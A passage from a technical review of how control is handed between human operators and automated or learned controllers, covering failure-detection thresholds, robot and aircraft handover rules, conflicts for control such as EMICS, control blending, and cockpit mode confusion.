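| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Time of detection |
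|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from each run's highest score | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Moving, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Moving, calibrated step by step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The step-by-step threshold scored best on a measure that combines accuracy and early warning. But if an operator took over for the rest of the run after any alarm, the takeover would be needless in more than a third of successful runs.

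Römer and colleagues set limits of 1% to 10% on the share of successful runs flagged, but even the two run-level methods exceeded them. This is probably because some tests used altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, while the calibration runs did not. The guarantee holds only if conditions stay the same. *SAFECAST* (2026) is one attempt to make detectors reliable when conditions change.

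Designers can also choose when in a run to accept more false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm by each step and provides a setting that makes the monitor more sensitive early or late in the run. For a landing, a designer might want fewer ordinary requests in the last few seconds, when a needless handover would do the most harm.

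### How many false alarms are too many?

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. They calculated that even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it interrupted fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

The limit on the false-alarm rate is so low because failures were uncommon and wasted little time. One policy failed in 66 of 481 runs. Stopping a failed run early saved only the time left before the robot would have given up, while a false alarm meant a reset and a whole new attempt. In 15 comparisons, no real monitor did better than never intervening. For an aircraft, where a failure can be a crash, the acceptable false-alarm rate would be much higher.

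### Choosing who does the whole episode

In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), the system chose a controller once, before the robot moved. The options were a person driving the robot by remote control, a learned controller and, in some tests, a ready-made controller. The learned controller improved with practice and from the person's demonstrations.

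Each demonstration carried a penalty of 1 and each failure a penalty of 5, to represent the person's time. The system estimated each controller's chance of success, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from earlier episodes that passed through similar states. It then chose the controller with the lowest expected penalty, adjusted to favor controllers with uncertain estimates so that it would learn more about them.

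Suppose the learned controller has an estimated 30% chance of failure, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 15%, which gives a cost of 0.75, so the robot tries the task itself. Without the subtraction, the cost would be 1.5 and the person would do the task.

In a simulated task, a robot arm pushed blocks across a table in 1,200 episodes. The best version of the system had an average total cost of 746, compared with at least 934 when all the demonstrations were collected at the start. Rigter and colleagues assumed that the person always succeeded, so the total cost would have been 1,200 if a person had done every episode.

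The results on a real robot were less favourable. In 400 attempts to drive through a partly closed door, the system asked for 142 demonstrations and had a total cost of 442, which implies 60 failures. When the same number of demonstrations were all given at the start, the cost was 517, which implies 75 failures. If a person had driven every time, the cost would have been 400. Neither method saved effort during the experiment, though the learned controller might have made up the difference later.

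This method can't produce chatter, and the person knows who will drive before the robot moves. But if the robot starts to go wrong halfway to the door, the system can't hand control to the person. Rigter and colleagues leave sequences of control choices within a task to future work.

### YRC-Bench

Danesh and colleagues studied the other extreme, a gate that chooses between a novice and an expert at every step. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 test environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot manipulation tasks. The novice was trained on easier or different versions of each task, and the gate must learn when to use the expert without training with it.

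To choose among possible gates, Danesh and colleagues simulated this situation with the training tasks. They trained a deliberately weak novice and let the ordinary novice play the expert. They then compared 23 methods, including the following:

- always using the expert, always using the novice, or tossing a coin at each step
- calling the expert at random, with a probability chosen in the simulated tests
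- calling the expert when the novice's confidence is low
- calling the expert when the situation looks unlike the training data.

No method was best in more than three environments. Calling the expert at random did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The existing methods' main weakness was that their rules were too simple. A gate trained by trial and error on the test tasks themselves, with access to the expert, did substantially better in ten environments.

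The success of random calls also shows that YRC-Bench doesn't penalize handovers. It only penalizes each step the expert controls, by a fixed amount. A gate that chooses at random with even odds at each step switches control at half of all steps on average, or ten times a second at 20 steps a second. No person could work that way, so the benchmark can't show whether a gate should decide at every step when the expert is human.

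### A latch in the middle of a flip

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VAPS, a system that protects humanoid robots during flips by combining checks at every step with handovers that can't be reversed. The normal policy performs the flip, an abort policy gives it up and tries to land the robot on its feet, and a protective policy makes the robot fall with as little damage to its head and hands as possible.

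Fifty times a second, VAPS estimates the chance that the normal policy will avoid a fall over the next second. It makes the same kind of estimate for the abort policy when needed. The normal policy keeps control while its estimate is above 0.2. Otherwise, the abort policy takes over if its estimate is above 0.87, and the protective policy does if not. If an abort starts to go wrong, control can move to the protective policy, but it never moves back. VAPS can therefore make at most two handovers in a flip.

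A false alarm ends a flip that would have succeeded, so Ju and colleagues set the first threshold to allow false alarms in at most 1% of stable runs, not 1% of steps. The table shows results for a simulated robot doing front flips under strong disturbances. In the "choose once" version, VAPS picks one of the two backups at the first alarm and keeps using it.

| Method | Completed flips | Falls | Head hits the ground |
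|---|---|---|---|
| Normal policy alone | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| With the abort policy only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| With the protective policy only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| VAPS, choose once | 59.6% | 26.2% | 2.2% |
| VAPS, full version | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The latch lowered the flip completion rate by 2.5 percentage points, losing about 4% of the flips the normal policy would have finished. This loss exceeded the 1% limit, probably because the disturbances in this test were harder than those in the stable runs used to set it. But the latch also made head impacts far less common. Letting VAPS re-evaluate a failing abort reduced them further and more than halved the average peak force on the head in falls.

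On a real robot, the normal policy's estimate separated eight successful side flips from five failures, with an average warning of about half a second. Eight successes without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 31%. In 15 of the 18 trials of the full system, the policy in control at the end achieved its goal.

A latch suits a flip well because the manoeuvre lasts only one or two seconds. The normal policy has also never learned to continue from a position far from its planned motion, so switching back to it after the robot has begun to abort would not help. A latch suits an aircraft on approach less well, because a policy that performed poorly in turbulence may fly well a minute later.

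### One landing, five rules

An example landing has three phases of one minute each. The policy flies better in calm air. The pilot flies better in turbulence, which lasts from 80 to 110 seconds, and in a gusty crosswind, which lasts from 150 seconds to touchdown. At 20 seconds, glare on the camera raises the score for two seconds. The score dips below the threshold ten times during the turbulence and ten more times during the crosswind, for a fifth of a second each time.

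To keep the example simple, assume that the score doesn't depend on who is flying and that the weather report correctly predicts the turbulence and the crosswind. The five rules are:

- **Step:** the pilot has control whenever the score is above the threshold.
- **Block:** every ten seconds, the gate compares the average score over the last ten seconds with the threshold.
- **Phase:** the pilot flies any phase for which the report predicts difficult conditions.
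- **Latch:** the gate checks at every step, but the pilot keeps control after the first handover.
- **Episode:** the pilot flies the whole landing if the report predicts difficult conditions at any point.

| Rule | Handovers | Pilot's total time | Policy flying in difficult conditions | Pilot flying in calm air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 45 | 58 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| Block | 3 | 50 s | 20 s | 10 s |
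| Phase | 1 | 120 s | 0 s | 60 s |
| Latch | 1 | 160 s | 0 s | 100 s |
| Episode | 0 | 180 s | 0 s | 120 s |

The step rule leaves the wrong side in control for the fewest seconds, but it splits the pilot's time into 23 turns of about 2.5 seconds each. That is shorter than the 3.3 seconds a pilot on approach needs just to make up for the delay in taking over.

The glare triggers the latch, so a false reading makes the pilot fly for a minute in calm air before the turbulence arrives. If the designer had calibrated the threshold on the worst scores of whole runs, the glare might not have triggered the latch. The pilot would then have taken over at 80 seconds and flown for 100 seconds.

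The best rule depends on the penalties assigned to flying time and handovers. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each second the policy flies in difficult conditions, 0.2 for each second the pilot flies in calm air, and 5 for each handover. The phase rule then has the lowest total penalty at 17, followed by the episode rule at 24, the latch at 25, the block rule at 37 and the step rule at 229. If the penalty for the pilot's time in calm air is also 1 per second, the block rule has the lowest total at 45, compared with 65 for the phase rule.

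### For and against committing early

An early decision gives the operator time to prepare. Under the phase rule, the pilot takes control 20 seconds before the turbulence and flies in calm air for 40 seconds before the crosswind. Some of the pilot's "unnecessary" flying is useful because it lets them settle into control before the difficult part. Under the block rule, the pilot gets control 10 seconds into the crosswind and only 20 seconds before touchdown.

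Handing over only after a problem appears can also be too late. For the policy that failed in 66 runs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues returned to many moments in each run and tried either letting the policy continue or making a scripted recovery first. In 32 of those runs, neither option had an estimated even chance of success at any moment they tested. A better trigger for choosing between these options would not have helped in those 32 runs, but using a different controller from the start might have.

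Committing early relies on forecasts, which are often wrong. The pilot flies a calm phase unnecessarily if the turbulence never comes, and if it comes in the first phase instead, the phase rule leaves the policy flying in it for up to a minute. The gate may also have much better evidence later, since a few seconds of actual turbulence show more about how well the policy handles it than a weather report does.

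Committing for longer makes these errors more serious and gives the operator more of the easy work. An operator who repeatedly has to fly a whole landing because of half a minute of turbulence may reasonably question whether the automation is useful.

### When phase boundaries are a good compromise

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intervenes by phase, in which the AI model GPT-6 Astra supervises a smaller robot policy. The supervisor normally checks every eight seconds whether the robot has made progress on the current phase, such as reaching for an object or grasping it. If the robot is stuck, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. It can move the robot itself only after two confirmed physical failures, and only for a limited number of steps before it returns control.

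In 200 simulated household scenes, this raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. The supervised robot still succeeded in 104 of the 115 scenes that the policy could do alone, and in 37 of the 85 that it couldn't. If b is the policy's own success rate, r the share of its successes that survive supervision and s the share of its failures that supervision rescues, intervening does no net harm when

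b(1 − r) ≤ (1 − b)s

With these values of r and s, supervision would lower the overall success rate of any policy that succeeds on its own more than 82% of the time. As policies improve, a supervisor therefore has to intervene more selectively.

Deciding at phase boundaries whether to hand over to a human operator makes sense if conditions are fairly steady within each phase and the gate can predict them at the start. Each phase also has to be much longer than the time the operator needs to take over. A one-minute phase gives a pilot time to settle and do useful work, but a five-second grasp probably doesn't.

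The boundary should also come at a good moment for a handover. An aircraft in level flight, or a robot arm that isn't holding anything, gives the new controller time to take over. A boundary halfway through the landing flare would be a poor choice, even if it were easy to detect.

Between phase boundaries, the gate still needs an emergency bypass like the one for timers. The bypass threshold should be based on the worst score in each successful run, because even a low false-trigger rate per step adds up and would soon make the phase rule behave like a step rule.

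The gate also has to detect each phase boundary reliably. If the final phase begins at 1,000 feet and the altitude reading wobbles around that height, the gate could make a new decision several times a second, and chatter could return. The designer can prevent this by not letting the gate return to an earlier phase unless the aircraft abandons the landing and starts a new approach.

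## Conflict when operator and machine can both take control

In most of the systems described so far, only the gate can transfer control. Many machines also let the operator take control or give it back, by pressing a button or moving the stick. If the gate assigns control to one side and the operator wants the other side to have it, each can keep undoing the other's handovers. Researchers call this a conflict for control.

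### How a conflict differs from chatter

Chatter needs only one decider, the gate. A conflict has two deciders, and neither of them has to be unsure of anything.

Suppose turbulence has just ended and the pilot still has control. The gate has thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 and reads the score once a second. The pilot sees a flock of birds ahead and wants to fly around it, but the birds don't affect the score. After losing control, the pilot takes a second to get it back.

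| Second | Score | Only the gate can switch | Pilot can switch too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 2 | 0.48 | Pilot | Pilot |
| 3 | 0.38 | Policy | Policy |
| 4 | 0.35 | Policy | Pilot |
| 5 | 0.36 | Policy | Policy |
| 6 | 0.34 | Policy | Pilot |
| 7 | 0.35 | Policy | Policy |
| 8 | 0.36 | Policy | Pilot |

The hysteresis band works well when only the gate can switch control, with one handover, but there are six once the pilot can switch too. Smoothing the score wouldn't help because it is already steady, and raising the upper threshold wouldn't help because the score never gets near it. Lowering the return threshold to 0.3 would end this conflict, but the pilot would then also keep control in ordinary calm air whenever the score settled at 0.35.

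A dwell time makes handovers less frequent but does not end the conflict. If the disagreement lasts T seconds, the machine waits m seconds before taking control back, and the operator needs r seconds to respond, there are about 2T/(m + r) handovers. In a one-minute disagreement with a one-second response time, a two-second wait gives about 40 handovers and a seven-second wait gives about 15.

Engineers can distinguish the two faults if the log records whether the gate or the operator started each handover. The gate starts handovers in both directions during chatter, but in only one direction during a conflict, when the operator starts those in the other.

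### EMICS

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, ran into this problem while testing a gate for robots that search disaster sites. The operator drives the robot from another room or lets it navigate by itself. Both the operator and the gate, called the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS), can switch between these modes.

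EMICS measures how much slower the robot is moving towards its goal than it should be. The target speed comes from a route planner whose map leaves out unexpected obstacles. EMICS smooths the shortfall by combining 6% of each new reading with 94% of the previous average. The largest shortfall it can register is 0.1 metres per second, so if the robot stops, the average takes 20 readings to pass 0.07.

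A high score here means that whoever has control is making poor progress. EMICS then switches control to the other side, even though the score doesn't show that it would do better.

The first version of EMICS switched whenever the average passed 0.07, a threshold Chiou and colleagues had chosen by replaying earlier runs and matching the moments when operators had decided to switch. In a pilot test it switched far too often, so they replaced the threshold with fuzzy logic, which sorts the shortfall into overlapping categories of small, medium and large. The new version switches if the shortfall is large, unless the robot is reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably getting out of a tight spot.

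With the published categories, the switching point for a robot that is stopped or moving forward is about 0.074, almost the same as before. Any improvement therefore probably came more from the rule about reversing than from the fuzzy logic.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. Sensor noise disrupted the robot's own navigation in one area, and in another the operator had to solve puzzles about rotated shapes. The table gives averages per run, with workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

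| Who could switch | Time | Workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418 s | 44 | 10.4 |
| EMICS only | 392 s | 29 | 3.1 |
| Both | 374 s | 33 | 13.6 |

The operator-only runs came from a session seven months earlier, so practice may explain why the other two conditions did better. When both the operator and EMICS could switch, EMICS made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches and the operators made the rest. Yet runs in which only EMICS could switch took just 5% longer, with three switches in total. Chiou and colleagues conclude that people switch for reasons other than performance, such as personality.

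The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing victims.

| Who could switch | Time | Workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (operator drove throughout) | 366 s | 39 | 0 |
| Operator only | 328 s | 26 | 9.1 |
| Both | 350 s | 30 | 15.1 |

This time EMICS didn't improve on the operator alone. Runs with EMICS took 22 seconds longer on average, though that difference could be chance. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to conflicts over control. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, but the goal in EMICS was still the centre of the room. It detected poor progress and switched to autonomous navigation, and the operator switched back. The same thing happened when operators struggled to get past a box in a doorway. Participants said they generally trusted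 EMICS but felt restricted and sometimes found it intrusive.

The switch counts fit this explanation. EMICS made 3.4 switches per run and the operators made 11.7, 2.6 more than when only they could switch. If all the extra switches were overrides, the operators reversed about three quarters of EMICS's switches.

Runs in which EMICS switched more often also took longer. The conflicts may have slowed the operators down, or EMICS may have stepped in more for people who were already slow.

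After each switch, EMICS restarted its average, which prevented it from switching again for a couple of seconds. The conflicts continued because the disagreements lasted longer than that.

### Adding the operator's intent, or looking ahead

EMICS would have had no reason to intervene if it had been able to detect that the operator was driving towards a sign. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) presents HierEMICS, a version that takes into account whether the operator is paying attention and where they seem to be heading. It also ranks its switching rules by how critical the situation is. In a simulated disaster site with 13 participants, HierEMICS led to fewer conflicts, fewer collisions and more efficient switching than EMICS.

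Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried to prevent disagreements by switching control before anything goes wrong. Their gate divides the planned route into sections according to the difficulties in each, such as rough ground or sensor noise. When the robot enters a section, the gate checks whether the operator or the robot's own navigation handled those difficulties better in earlier simulations.

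Fifteen people drove a simulated robot with this gate and with EMICS, and 14 of them produced usable data. Ramesh and colleagues told participants that they had the same authority as the machine. Participants had to say "conflict" when they overrode a switch, and the experimenter separately counted every override made within two seconds of a switch.

| Average per run | EMICS | Predictive gate |
|---|---|---|
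| Conflicts counted by experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Switches of all kinds | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Time to finish | 171 s | 178 s |
| Share of time the operator drove | 36% | 45% |
| Response time on a second task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

By the experimenter's count, there were about two thirds fewer conflicts with the predictive gate than with EMICS. The total number of switches fell only from 13.7 to 11.8, a difference that could be chance, so a designer who counted only switches would have missed most of the improvement. Each conflict involves at least two switches, one by the machine and one by the operator, so conflicts account for about 13 of the switches with EMICS but only about 4 with the predictive gate.

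The comparison gave the predictive gate an advantage, because the researchers had programmed it with the difficulties in each section, while EMICS could respond only after the robot slowed down. In a real collapsed building, a robot would have to detect rough ground and sensor noise for itself, and it would sometimes be wrong. The predictive gate also left the operator driving for longer, which probably explains the slower responses on the second task. Even so, nine of the 14 participants preferred the predictive gate, four had no preference and one preferred EMICS.

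### Giving the operator priority

The simplest way to end conflicts is to stop the machine from taking control away from the operator. In the experiment with the real robot, operators performed best under this rule.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested a strict version with 14 people and a robot arm. Moving the joystick gave the operator control immediately, and letting go returned it to the policy. On two tasks with a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup, this arrangement succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 8% for the policy alone and 35% for the operator alone. People needed to steer 44% of the time, and they rated the workload about a third lower than when they controlled the arm alone.

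Under this rule, an operator who lets go of the joystick just to look at the scene loses control. This is harmless if the arm is moving slowly towards a cup, but a pilot would need a more deliberate way to give control back, such as a button.

Priority also fails if the operator can't use it. In Flip-Team, the switching model described earlier, a human in control gives up control only if both sides agree. Banik and Hovakimyan justify this rule by the human's higher authority. They also point out that a tired or overly trusting operator will step in later than an alert one. An unconscious pilot, like the student in the F-16, can't agree to give up control.

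An exception for emergencies should therefore depend mainly on evidence that the operator has stopped responding. Disagreement is poor evidence of this, since an operator who is fighting the machine for control is still responding. EMICS was most useful when a robot stood idle because its operator was busy with something else. A gate that lets the machine take control only when the operator is inactive would keep most of that benefit and avoid most of the conflicts.

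### Lockouts after an override

A milder rule lets the machine take control, but not for a while after the operator has overridden it. Zhou and colleagues apply this lockout to the robot's gripper so that the policy doesn't drop something the operator has just picked up. On the real robot, the policy can't open or close the gripper for five seconds after the operator has done so. In simulation, the lockout ends once the policy has tried twice to open or close it.

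The lockout has to last longer than the disagreement. Suppose the pilot needs a minute to fly around the birds and takes a second to respond each time the machine takes control. With a five-second lockout, the machine takes control ten times. Doubling the lockout after each override, to 10, 20 and then 40 seconds, reduces this to three. Repeated overrides are good evidence that the operator means it, so the machine should wait longer after each one.

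A better lockout would end when something changes, for instance when the robot has a new goal or the score has risen and fallen again. A lockout that ends on a timer lets the machine repeat the same mistake for the same reason, as the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system did.

A machine can also learn from overrides. In *LAMS*, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, in which a joystick controls only some of a robot arm's movements at a time and a language model chooses which ones. When the user corrects the choice, the system keeps the correction as an example. By the third trial, the ten participants needed significantly fewer manual switches with this system than with two simpler methods, while a version that didn't learn was no better than the simpler of the automatic methods. The human steered throughout, so the study didn't test handovers of the whole robot, but a gate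 could learn from overrides in the same way.

### Negotiating and explaining

Chiou and colleagues suggest that the operator and the machine should negotiate. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to hand over control, while the machine could insist if the situation was critical. Members of the same group built a negotiating version of EMICS in 2022. The robot had fewer collisions under this version than under the original, and operators found it less intrusive.

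Negotiation takes time and needs a rule for when the two sides don't agree. *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, by Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann, applies negotiation to a robot that walks patients to examination rooms. The paper notes that negotiators usually reach agreement because a deadline presses them, and that many technical systems have no natural deadline. A robot in a corridor can stop while it negotiates, but an aircraft on approach has a deadline, which may pass before the pilot has understood the proposal.

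Disagreements end sooner if the machine explains why it switched modes. EMICS announces each switch with an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice, but these give only the new mode. If the message were "no progress towards the room's centre", an operator reading a hazard sign would know at once that the machine had the wrong goal. An explanation can also reveal a problem the operator has missed, such as a failing sensor, and so lead the operator to accept the switch.

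The evidence that explanations reduce conflicts is thin. Ramesh and colleagues recommend them partly because of a remark by the participant who preferred EMICS. This participant admitted that the predictive gate was better, but said EMICS made "silly mistakes" that were easy to spot and correct, whereas a smarter system's mistakes would be harder to detect. Explanations also can't resolve a difference in goals, because the operator may understand exactly why the machine is trying to take control and still want to read the sign.

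### The case for blending

Blending avoids the struggle over who has control, because both sides always have some. There is no abrupt handover, and a noisy score does much less harm. In the earlier example, the operator's command is 1 metre per second and the robot's is 0.4. If noise shifts the weight between them by 0.05, the speed changes by 0.03 metres per second. Under traded control, a score that crosses the threshold changes the speed by 0.6 metres per second.

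In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much control the robot should have. Eight students guided a robot's arm towards an object by moving their own arms. The robot's confidence rose as its arm got closer to the object the robot had picked as the target. In "timid" mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never reached 100%. In "aggressive" mode, the robot took full control once its confidence passed a minimum. In half the tasks, the robot picked the wrong object at first.

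When the robot was right and the task was hard, every participant was faster with aggressive help. When the robot was wrong, timid help was better on both easy and hard tasks. Overall, tasks took 19 seconds longer on average with aggressive help, a large difference given that a typical task took 28 seconds. Participants also said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode after seeing it make a mistake.

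The strongest argument for blending as a remedy for conflict is that, if the machine is wrong, an operator who still has part of the control can correct it without first winning control back. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the robot's share should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

Javdani and colleagues developed a method that lets a robot help before it knows what the operator wants. For each possible movement, the robot estimates the cost of then reaching each goal, weights these costs by how likely each goal is, and chooses the movement with the lowest total. Suppose two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, and the operator could be reaching for either. Moving forward brings the arm closer to both cups, so the robot can help from the start, whereas one that waits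 until it is confident would do nothing for most of the way. People using this method reached their goals faster and with less input than with a robot that predicts the goal before acting.

Zhou and colleagues directly compared blending with operator takeovers. One version of blending gives each side half the control whenever the operator moves the joystick. The other sets the shares by how closely the two commands agree. The policy gets 99.8% of the control when the commands point the same way, each side gets half when they are at right angles, and the operator gets 99.8% when they are opposite.

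| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 44% | 35% | 49 | 54 |
| Operator takes over | 66% | 77% | 32 | 36 |
| Equal shares | 44% | 64% | 53 | 39 |
| Shares based on agreement | 75% | 67% | 31 | 41 |

Equal shares did badly in simulation, probably because one task required people to push against the policy for a long time. Blending had removed the handovers, but the operator and the policy could still disagree. With equal shares, opposite commands of the same size cancel out and the arm stops. Basing the shares on agreement solves this by giving the operator almost full control in a direct conflict, much like a takeover. The study compared each method only with the operator alone, so it doesn't establish whether takeovers or agreement-based blending is better.

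### Who is responsible for a blended motion?

The main objection to blending is that nobody can say who is responsible for what the machine does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their arm could hit an obstacle that both the operator and the machine were trying to avoid, like the aircraft and the mast in the earlier example. Neither would have commanded the movement that caused the collision. With traded control, the log would at least record who was in control.

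With a log of both commands and their weights, investigators could simulate what each command would have done alone. If the policy's command would have hit the obstacle and the operator's would have missed it, the policy was at fault. If both would have missed it, the fault lies in the rule that combined them, and so with its designer.

The operator's command may not show what the operator wanted. Suppose the operator's and the policy's commands are weighted equally, and the policy is trying to reverse at 0.4 metres per second. An operator who wants to go forward at 1 metre per second has to command 2.4. That command would look reckless in the log, even though the operator was only compensating for the policy.

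Operators may also feel less responsible. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, cites a grasping experiment in which more robot autonomy improved performance but weakened people's sense that they were the ones acting. Some people will accept worse performance to keep that sense. Zhou and colleagues also tested their system with an experienced robot user who has quadriplegia. With assistance, he finished the tasks on the real arm about 15% faster and succeeded just as often, but he preferred to do all the steering himself.

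Traded control doesn't always make it clear who was responsible for an accident either. If a pilot receives control one second before an impact, the log shows that the pilot had control, even though the pilot could have done nothing to prevent it. The objection to blending is therefore strong only if the alternative is a system with long, clear turns. It is much weaker if the alternative is a system that chatters, or one in which operator and machine keep taking control from each other, because knowing who had control in the last second does little to establish who could have avoided the accident.

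## Mode confusion in the cockpit

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about who has control or what the automation is doing. In a conflict for control, by contrast, the operator and the machine disagree about who should have it. A gate that chatters will probably cause more mode confusion. A hysteresis band prevents chatter, but it can also make it harder for a pilot to work out who is flying.

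### Modes that change on their own

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) start from the older idea of a mode error, in which a person does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. In one airliner they describe, pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle on the same display, where 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who intends that angle but enters it in vertical speed mode would descend about four times as fast as intended.

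With simple devices, a mode error has no effect until a person does something. Newer autopilots also change modes by themselves, such as when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the pilot's settings would make it unsafe. A pilot who misses such a change can therefore make an error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods use the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track what the automation is doing and predict what it will do next.

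One example is an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one selected earlier. Selecting it at that point also switched the autopilot to "open descent" mode, which the pilot had not intended. In this mode, the engines went to idle and the automation ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash because the engines were idling.

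Mode changes that the crew didn't directly command are called "indirect". Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that automation is most likely to surprise a crew when it acts without an immediate instruction, the crew doesn't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews usually discover the problem when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and rarely from the displays. They may therefore have little time to recover.

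### What twenty pilots knew about their autopilot

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown this type of automated cockpit for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a one-hour scenario with an instructor as the second pilot, while the researchers asked questions and introduced failures.

Just before takeoff, researchers asked 20 pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot also disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and only three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly, so most were wrong about whether they or the autothrottle would control the engines. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting it was standard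 procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

| Question | Pilots with a full answer |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 |
| Which autothrottle modes the display will show during takeoff | 5 of 20 |
| The height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| All three ways to leave the approach mode once it has locked on to the runway signals | 3 of 20 |

Another question was about a mode change that the pilot doesn't command. If a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the system switches to a different climb mode to keep the aircraft's speed safe. None of the six newer pilots knew what would happen, and five of the 14 experienced ones didn't know either.

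On the final approach, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal, which guides the aircraft down to the runway. The guidance bars disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at that display.

Most of these results concern what pilots knew, and some of the questions were about unusual situations. The glideslope failure is better evidence of what pilots miss, but Sarter and Woods didn't time the responses. The study therefore shows that trained pilots can overlook a change in front of them, but not how often they do.

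Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran full simulated flights on the Airbus A320, a more advanced aircraft, and still found mode errors and surprises. Pilots also seemed to intervene late or not at all more often, possibly because the automation did more by itself.

### Searching for confusion by computer

A designer can look for some kinds of mode confusion before anyone flies the aircraft. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the automation and the pilot's simplified mental model of it as sets of states with rules for moving between them. A program tries every possible sequence of events on both and looks for disagreements. The design passes if the pilot's model always matches the automation on the modes that matter, even though it leaves out many details.

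Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 crews flew simulated airliners. One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet with "altitude capture" armed, which should have made the aircraft level off there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. With nothing armed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 only after the captain stepped in. The only sign that the capture was no longer armed was the disappearance of a word from the mode display.

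A pilot could plausibly assume that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. Rushby's program compared this mental model with the autopilot and found the captain's sequence of events in 0.24 seconds. As Rushby repaired the design, the program found two more mismatches. In the first, a repair that other researchers had proposed caused the altitude-hold button to disarm the capture unexpectedly. In the second, a pilot who pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture could find the aircraft still levelling off. After Rushby had dealt with both, the program checked all seven remaining mode combinations and found no mismatches.

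Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied the same kind of search to the specification of a system for drivers. They found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one outcome, all caused by three ambiguities. In another check, they found 52 transitions at which the system failed to show the driver its internal state properly.

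These searches are thorough, but only for the mental model the designer chooses, and they can't show how many pilots hold that model. As Rushby acknowledges, they also leave out the demands on a pilot's attention, which are the main worry with chatter.

### Does chatter cause mode confusion?

Every handover changes the mode, and pilots fail to notice some mode changes. This suggests that a gate that makes more handovers will leave the pilot confused more often.

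Every handover changes the mode by definition, because the mode includes who has control. A handover is an unusually important mode change because it determines whether anyone is flying, while many autopilot mode changes affect only how the machine flies.

Good evidence shows that pilots miss mode changes, but most of it concerns changes shown as words and symbols on a display. Pilots are less likely to miss a handover that sets off the warnings required when an airliner's autopilot disengages. They may well miss the gate taking control back without a warning.

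More handovers do not necessarily mean more confusion. Suppose a pilot misses 5% of handovers, however far apart they are. Over two minutes, one gate switches control every two seconds and another switches it every 30 seconds.

The fast gate makes 60 handovers, of which the pilot misses three on average, while the slow gate makes four, of which the pilot misses 0.2. A mistaken belief about who has control lasts only until the next handover, because the pilot either notices that handover or misses it too, in which case control returns to where the pilot thought it was. Each mistake therefore lasts two seconds with the fast gate and 30 with the slow one, so the pilot is wrong for a total of about six seconds with either.

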